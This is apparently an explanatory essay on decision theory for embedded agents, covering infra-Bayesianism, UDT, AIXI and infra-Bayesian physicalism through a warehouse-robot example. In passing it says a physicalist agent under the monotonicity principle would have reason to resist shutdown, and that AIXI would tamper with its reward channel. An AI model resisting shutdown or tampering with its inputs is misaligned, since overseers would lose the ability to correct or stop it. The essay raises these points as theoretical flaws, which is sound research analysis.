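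The driver rescues the hitchhiker only if he expects to be paid later. Suppose being alive with the money is worth 0.5, being alive without it is worth 0.4 and dying is worth 0. In the environment where the driver predicts refusal, he leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. Even a hitchhiker who would have paid gets 0 there, and he can't show that the driver was wrong because he never reaches the town. Paying and refusing therefore both have a worst case of 0, although a real driver would rescue a hitchhiker who would pay and leave one who would refuse to die.

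Suppose the driver acts against his prediction one time in a hundred. A hitchhiker who would pay then sometimes gets to town even when the driver predicted he would refuse, and he falsifies that prediction by paying. If falsifying a prediction earns unlimited reward, any positive chance of doing so is enough to rule out that prediction as the worst case. The worst-case values become 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing.

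But the mathematics works better if Nirvana is worth no more than the best ordinary outcome, which is 1. Paying then has a worst case of only 0.01, the chance of reaching Nirvana in the environment where the driver predicts refusal. The hitchhiker still pays, but by a margin of 0.005 instead of 0.391. Such a small margin can easily lead to a mistake. If his prior gives equal weight to this driver and to a kind one who rescues everybody, refusing scores ½·0.005 + ½·0.5 = 0.2525 and paying scores ½·0.01 + ½·0.4 = 0.205. He therefore refuses, although paying would score 0.398 with accurate numbers.

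Infra-Bayesianism can represent the hitchhiker problem directly, by listing what follows from each complete policy. Translating the problem into an environment that responds only to actions would make a practical learning algorithm much easier to find, but the translation fails. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* ends with a theorem that connects the best policy in the translated problem to the best policy in the original, under a condition called pseudocausality, which is closely tied to the chance of exposing a wrong prediction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents the theorem as giving a sufficient condition for the agent to approximate the best decision.

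### Endless streams and real-valued readings

The basic theory works for any compact metric space of outcomes. The interval from 0 to 1 is one such space, and so is the space of infinite sequences of readings from that interval, so the theory already covers real-valued sensors and infinite histories. The weak topology also suits endless streams, because two environments that behave almost identically for a billion steps before diverging are close under it, much as they would be for a discounting agent.

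Updating is more restrictive, because the rule applies only to continuous functions. If readings come from a finite set, any finite history meets this requirement. For example, the function that equals 1 on streams starting with 0, 0, 1 and equals 0 on all other streams is continuous, because it depends only on the first three entries. But suppose the pressure on a gripper can be any number from 0 to 1, and the robot learns only whether it is above 0.5. The corresponding function jumps at 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply.

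The remedy is to update on a likelihood L(x), the probability that a true pressure of x would produce the signal the robot received. If L is continuous, the robot can combine the utility f, for cases where it gets the signal, with the utility g, for cases where it doesn't:

L(x)·f(x) + (1 − L(x))·g(x).

For instance, the chance of a "high" signal might rise smoothly from 0 at a pressure of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, which is realistic because real sensors are noisy. The formula still divides zero by zero if an exact real-valued reading has probability zero in every environment, because λ is then always 0. The designer can avoid this by quantising the readings first, and then the outcomes no longer include the exact pressures.

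For processes that never end, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers a generalised Markov decision process, though time still moves in steps. Each state and action leads to a set of possible probability distributions for the next state. With a discount factor, the process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. With a finite horizon, there is an algorithm for finding an optimal policy, which may also depend on the time.

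These processes give a designer a safer way to group similar situations. Suppose the robot treats all dented parcels as one state, although a fast grab holds some of them with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.7. An ordinary model has to use a single probability, which will be wrong for most parcels. With a set containing both probabilities, the robot can plan for 0.5, and its average results will be at least as good as planned. This doesn't help with the red and blue labels from the supplier example, because the difference there is in what the supplier predicts, not in how the parcels behave.

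### What the agent can learn

Kosoy argues for using the worst case mainly because it gives guarantees. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of what it could have achieved had it known the right hypothesis from the start. For a learnable class of hypotheses, regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so in the limit the agent does at least as well as the right hypothesis guarantees. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the real environment only has to belong to one of these sets. The agent never needs to find out which member it is.

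Guarantees like this are weaker for less probable hypotheses. If the average regret over the prior is R and a hypothesis has prior probability p, the regret on that hypothesis is at most R/p. With utilities between 0 and 1, an average regret of 0.001 gives no useful bound for a hypothesis with prior probability 0.001, because the limit is then 1, the largest regret possible. A bound that is equally strong for every hypothesis generally requires a limit on how complex the hypotheses can be.

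*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to agents that face Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging repeatedly. This suits a robot that deals with the same supplier every day. It gives weaker support for paying in a one-time counterfactual mugging, where the agent can't learn what Omega does and has to rely on its prior, as Dai's agent does.

Learning also requires that mistakes be reversible. Suppose a robot has two levers. One starts the belt and the other destroys the robot, and the robot has no evidence about which is which. Whichever lever it pulls first, it is destroyed under one of the two hypotheses, and if it never pulls either, the belt stays idle under both. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses, so they don't form a learnable class. Infra-Bayesianism was meant for worlds too complex to model, and it does little about such traps.

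### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Kosoy has the agent assume the worst case only within each hypothesis and average over hypotheses as a Bayesian would. An agent that always expected the worst would be useless, since a meteor might hit at any moment whatever it did. Suppose the agent assigns 95 per cent probability to a normal world, where one action is worth 0.8 and another 0.6, and 5 per cent to a world where anything could happen. The worst case in the second world is 0 for both actions, so they score 0.76 and 0.57, and the second world doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

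This answer depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses. If a single set contained both the normal world and the meteor, the agent would consider only the case where the meteor hits. It would then prefer any action with even a little value in its last minutes, such as saying goodbye to its family, to everything it could achieve on an ordinary day. If the meteor is instead a separate hypothesis with a probability of 5 per cent, the agent calls its family only if it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

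The decision problems don't require pessimism. One reader noticed that an agent could judge each policy by its best case and be punished without limit for falsifying a prediction. In counterfactual mugging, the best cases are then 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, just as before. Kosoy agreed that the reversed trick works in Newcomb's problem, but best-case reasoning gives no guarantee comparable to the one for learning, so the case for pessimism depends on its guarantees.

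The encoding doesn't make the search for a policy easier either. For a predictor that considers every history, the set needs an environment for each deterministic policy, which means 2¹⁰²³ environments in the earlier example with two readings, two actions and ten steps. If falsified predictions earn unlimited reward and every wrong prediction can come to light, the worst environment for a policy is always the one that predicts it correctly. The agent can therefore skip the others, but it is then comparing policies against an accurate predictor, as UDT1.1 does. Ordinary AIXI doesn't need less computation. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, competes with all agents whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps, and its computing time is on the order of t·2ˡ. For programs of only 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ times t.

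## What counts as the same agent receiving the same input in a physical world?

UDT1 finds its influence by searching each world program for places that call S, or an equivalent program, on the input X. These places are easy to find in Dai's examples because the code calls S explicitly. In a program that computed the motion of every particle in a warehouse, S would appear only as a pattern in how electrons move through the sorting robot's processor. Applying UDT1 there would require a rule for which patterns count as running S.

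*Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, so the designer's preferences about the physical world must be translated into preferences about how that program runs. If the translation is faithful, the output that is best under the translated preferences is also best under the original ones. Dai calls this translation the second major open problem, after logical uncertainty.

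For the sorting robot, the designer needs a rule for which arrangements of particles count as an unbroken parcel, and another for which count as S receiving X. If the first rule is wrong, the robot will protect the wrong thing, and if the second is wrong, it will calculate the effects of the wrong event. Dai also suggests that, by default, the agent should have preferences about all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that they all exist physically. The rules would then have to work for structures that look nothing like our physics.

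The second rule must cover more than identical code, because logically equivalent programs count too, as do programs that match S on only some inputs. Suppose the owner rewrites the robot's software in another language and installs it on a second robot, and the new version gives different commands only for parcels above 20 kilograms. The first robot's choice still determines what the second one does with lighter parcels. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the theory leaves this judgement to the mathematical intuition.

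Nesov removed the marked calls in *Controlling Constant Programs*, a post from 2010. The call to the agent in a world program can be replaced with the agent's own code. The resulting program takes no input, always returns the same value and doesn't mark which part is the agent, so the agent must work out for itself how the value depends on its action. Nesov argues that the agent can still control this program, even though its output is fixed, because the agent may be unable to infer that output from the logical facts it knows. It can instead infer conditional facts, such as "if S returns 'lift' on X, the world program returns 10", and choose the action with the best inferred result.

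LessWrong's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of the mathematical intuition. As in Nesov's local decisions, the agent reasons from statements about what its own program does. This doesn't require a list of calls, but deriving anything useful from an atom-by-atom description of a warehouse would be extremely hard. An agent that relies on proofs could also make the kind of error that leads it to take 5 dollars instead of 10.

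### Two sensors, two inputs

Even if everyone agrees on which hardware runs S, two copies rarely receive exactly the same X. Suppose two robots measure the same voltage on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise puts their readings 0.001 apart. Each robot rounds its reading to a level of width h. Their rounded inputs differ if a boundary between levels falls between the two readings. If the true voltage falls at random relative to the boundaries, this happens with probability 0.001/h, as long as h is at least 0.001.

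| Sensor | Width of a level | Chance that one reading matches | Chance that 100 independent readings all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.984 | about 0.20 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.744 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0 | 0 |

Better sensors and longer histories make a match less likely. If their joint sensors report a thousand times a second, two robots would record identical 4-bit readings for a full second with a probability of about one in ten million. If one robot starts a single reading before the other, their histories always differ in length, so they never match.

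Whether this matters to UDT1 depends on the problem. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs S on its own measurement of the voltage. For any reading X, the predictor is as likely to use X as the robot is to receive it. Taking one box on X gains $1,000,000 in the runs where the predictor uses X, and loses $1,000 in the runs where the robot receives it. UDT1 counts both kinds of run, so it takes one box even if the two readings never match.

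This works because the gains from separate inputs add up. The gains don't add up when two robots have to lift a long parcel together. Suppose they earn 10 points if both lift it, 4 if both leave it for a human, and nothing if only one lifts. As in the button game, UDT1 finds the better outcome if both receive X, but if their inputs differ, it requires information about how its output on one input relates to its output on the other.

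Let q be the probability that a given robot receives X, and m the probability that the other robot also receives X if the first does. Both receive X with probability mq, and exactly one does with probability 2(1 − m)q. Suppose the mathematical intuition treats outputs on different inputs as independent and predicts that S will leave the parcel on every input except X. In the runs where X occurs, lifting on X contributes 10mq points and leaving contributes 4mq + 8(1 − m)q, so lifting is better only if m is above 4/7. With a single 8-bit reading, m is 0.744 and UDT1 lifts. With 100 readings, m is below 4/7 at both 4 and 8 bits. The same calculation then applies to every history, so the robots always leave the parcel, as the intuition predicted.

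An intuition that treated S's outputs on neighbouring inputs as correlated would avoid this. If it gave the other robot the same probability of matching S's output, whatever that output was, lifting would win by 10 to 4. Such a correlation is often real. A program that adds 0.001 to a reading before calling S will usually return what S returns for the original reading, especially if S only compares the reading with a threshold. But the intuition has to derive the correlation from S's code rather than assume that similar inputs always lead to similar outputs, because in Dai's two-copy game the copies win only if their outputs differ.

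UDT1.1 doesn't need the correlation, since it chooses one policy for all the inputs. It makes that choice without using any readings, so sensor noise can't affect it. The policy "always lift" earns 10 points however noisy the sensors are. If the right command depends on the voltage, the robots can share a threshold. When the voltage is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, their readings fall on opposite sides of the threshold with probability 0.001, although their 8-bit inputs differ with probability 0.256.

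A designer could instead help UDT1 by using coarser sensors, but the agent would then have less information. A 4-bit sensor gives the same reading for 0.32 and 0.37, so the agent could damage a parcel that breaks at 0.36. UDT1.1 can keep the finer sensor and choose a policy that ignores the extra digits wherever they don't help.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why the boundary between an agent and its world matters. Alexei plays a video game. He observes it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he isn't in the game. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Her own action is one of the facts about the world she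 is reasoning about.

Copies make Emmy's boundary even harder to draw. Suppose two Emmy robots run the same code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether one of them should act as though she steers both depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself". Under UDT, the boundary goes around the computation, so she steers both.

They also show how an agent can go wrong by thinking of its choice as a physical event. Suppose a robot is confident that it almost always turns left. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it turn right, but the damage would probably make it do other harmful things too. If the robot considers what the world is like when its body turns right, turning right looks terrible, so it turns left for a bad reason. Under UDT, the robot instead considers what follows if S returns "right" on X. A badly damaged circuit no longer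 runs S, so the damage shouldn't count against that output. This answer again needs a rule for when a circuit stops running S.

Emmy can also alter her own inputs and outputs. The sorting robot might tape over its camera, overwrite its memory or replace its gripper. UDT can score these acts like any others, provided the world program contains their effects. Tape on the camera changes the next X, and a new gripper changes what happens when S returns "lift". The robot gains nothing by feeding itself pleasant images, because its utility depends on the execution history of the world program. AIXI's rewards, by contrast, arrive through its input channel, so it would interfere with that channel if doing so would raise them.

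Rewiring the processor may also leave it running a different program. The world program then no longer calls S there, so the policy that S chose no longer determines what the robot does. A UDT agent can still evaluate the rewiring in advance, but only if it can predict how the new program would behave.

AIXI can't correctly represent the loss of its own body. If the universe follows simple laws, AIXI's hypothesis about it consists of those laws plus some extra code. This code overrides the laws at the motors to insert AIXI's actions, and copies out the readings at the sensors. One LessWrong contributor pointed out that the code keeps working in the model even when the rest of the machine is gone. If AIXI considers an act that would crush its processor but spare the motors and sensors, it expects to keep acting and seeing afterwards.

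Another contributor replied that AIXI could study similar machines and find a simpler hypothesis, in which ordinary physics produces its actions and they stop when the machine does. The first contributor answered that a hypothesis with no place to insert AIXI's actions gives every action the same utility, so it doesn't affect what AIXI chooses. AIXItl, the computable version, has a related problem. It might notice that its memory chips mirror its calculations, but it would make no effort to protect them from cosmic rays, because it assumes it will keep choosing as it does now.

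### Searching physics for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Diffractor published in late 2021, is the most developed proposal for doing without fixed ports. Kosoy explained the motivation to Filan in episode 14 of AXRP. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, but an agent such as AIXI has to predict pixels, so each of its hypotheses needs bridge rules that translate one into the other. These rules can be far more complicated than the laws, and they distort what the agent finds plausible. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, which is a very simple event in the agent's data. AIXI therefore gives substantial probability to the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in the laws singles out that camera.

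A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code, G, which takes a history and returns an action. The agent looks for places where the universe runs G and expects to see whatever inputs G receives there.

The theory has to define what it means for the universe to run a program. It uses a set Φ of possible physical histories and a set Γ of computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical history and the computational universe. As in ordinary infra-Bayesianism, it contains a set of distributions, and it can leave the programs' outputs completely unspecified.

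To test whether the universe runs a program that returns 0 or 1, the agent compares what the physical world would be like in each case. If the two descriptions are identical, there is no reason to think the program is running. If they have nothing in common, the program is certainly running. If they overlap, the program runs with probability at least their total variation distance, which is 1 minus the overlap. Suppose a parcel ends up on one of two shelves, and the probability that it ends up on shelf 1 is 0.9 if the program returns 0 and 0.2 if it returns 1. The overlap is 0.2 for shelf 1 plus 0.1 for shelf 2, or 0.3, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

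Kosoy applies the same test to the agent's own experience. Suppose an agent wonders whether it is about to see a red room. It imagines first that G would raise the left arm on seeing one, and then that G would raise the right arm instead. If a hypothesis gives a different physical world in each case, that hypothesis predicts the agent will see a red room.

The general definition uses subsets of Γ. Let α be the set of computational universes consistent with what has happened physically. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If the product is 63 in every member of α, the physical universe has computed it. If the product is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

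A function called the bridge transform turns a belief about pairs (γ, φ), where γ is a computational universe and φ a physical history, into a belief about triples (γ, α, φ). It allows any belief that meets two conditions:

- γ always belongs to α.
- If one changes γ by any fixed rule, discards the cases where the new γ lies outside α, and then ignores α, the result is still allowed by the original hypothesis.

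Suppose a hypothesis puts the parcel on shelf 1 if G returns 0, and on shelf 2 if G returns 1. When the parcel is on shelf 1, α can't contain both outputs, because changing 0 to 1 would give a case the hypothesis excludes, so the universe must be running G. If the hypothesis instead puts the parcel on shelf 1 whatever G returns, it allows that change, so α can contain both outputs and the universe needn't be running G.

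The definition also applies to noisy copies. If a hypothesis includes the fact that G returns the same command on two neighbouring readings, any physical evidence that determines one output also determines the other. The universe then runs G on both readings or on neither. Two robots' choices can therefore be linked without identical inputs, but the agent has to know enough about its own code to see the link.

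### Choosing a policy without ports

A physicalist agent picks a whole policy in advance, as UDT1.1 does. For each policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which G behaves as that policy requires and considers the worst expected loss among them. Loss, which plays the role of negative utility, depends on which computations the universe runs and what they return, so the agent can care about things it never observes.

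Like Nesov's agent, the physicalist agent treats its decision as a statement about its own program and looks for the consequences. Nesov's agent proves them from a fixed definition of the world, whereas the physicalist agent has many hypotheses about how computation and physics are connected, and evidence can favour some of them over others. The physicalist agent also has a test for whether the universe runs its program, so it can consider worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. Such worlds usually don't affect its choice.

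Physicalism differs from UDT in how it treats false memories. UDT makes an agent responsible for its output on every input, including one invented to deceive it. According to Kosoy, an agent that reasons this way can't trust its memory, and so can't have good guarantees about learning. The physicalist agent takes responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of that history, and G would have taken the actions recorded there. Sleep doesn't break this continuity, because the sequence resumes where it stopped. If Omega simulates the agent on its real past followed by "heads", the agent is therefore responsible for the answer, but it isn't responsible for what a copy does after waking up with an invented past.

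The theory also deals sensibly with the loss of an agent's body. If an act destroys the machine, the universe stops running G on later histories unless another copy exists, so the agent doesn't expect to keep acting through undamaged motors. Kosoy and Diffractor proved that the theory gives each policy the same score as the ordinary theory when the environment has fixed ports and responds only to actual actions. With predictors, the scores can differ for a selfish agent, because a physicalist counts being simulated as a real experience.

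### What it costs

The number of copies has no meaning in this theory. Kosoy compares two servers in separate rooms, two servers side by side, and a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. The first case looks like two copies, but she sees no principled point at which two copies become one. The agent therefore considers only whether the universe runs G on a given history. If noise gives two robots different histories, the theory does distinguish them, as two things that the agent experiences.

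The agent can't prefer a real object to a simulation of it either. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run computations that describe paperclips, and doesn't care what runs them. Some philosophers would welcome this, but it's an odd property for a robot that is meant to deliver physical parcels.

The strangest drawback is the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations in the universe can never increase an agent's loss. The principle follows from the bridge transform. In the example where the parcel goes to shelf 1 whatever G returns, α may contain both outputs or only the true one. The agent can therefore never be sure that a program is not running, since a more detailed description of the universe might reveal that it is. Because the agent judges by the worst case, a preference that some program not run has no effect on its actions.

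Under this principle, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can't make matters worse, however much suffering it contains. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down, and must regard an extra copy of itself as harmless or better. But humans can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Diffractor considered several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that one should accept the consequences.

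*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the beliefs in which α is as large as possible, so that the universe runs no more than the evidence requires. If the parcel goes to shelf 1 in either case, the agent now concludes that the universe isn't running G, and it can prefer that outcome. Kosoy and Diffractor had earlier considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning. The change gives up a property of the original theory, in which a more detailed description of the universe can only narrow the agent's beliefs about which computations are running.

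The 2025 work still uses finite sets of computations and physical histories, and the original theory also fixes the number of steps in advance. A robot with real-valued sensors and no set end to its job fits either version only if its readings are rounded and its running time is cut off. When Kosoy spoke to Filan, she and Diffractor had not proved any bounds on a physicalist agent's loss, but she expected a simple one to hold. If a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The requirement that such an experiment exist excludes traps like the robot's two levers.
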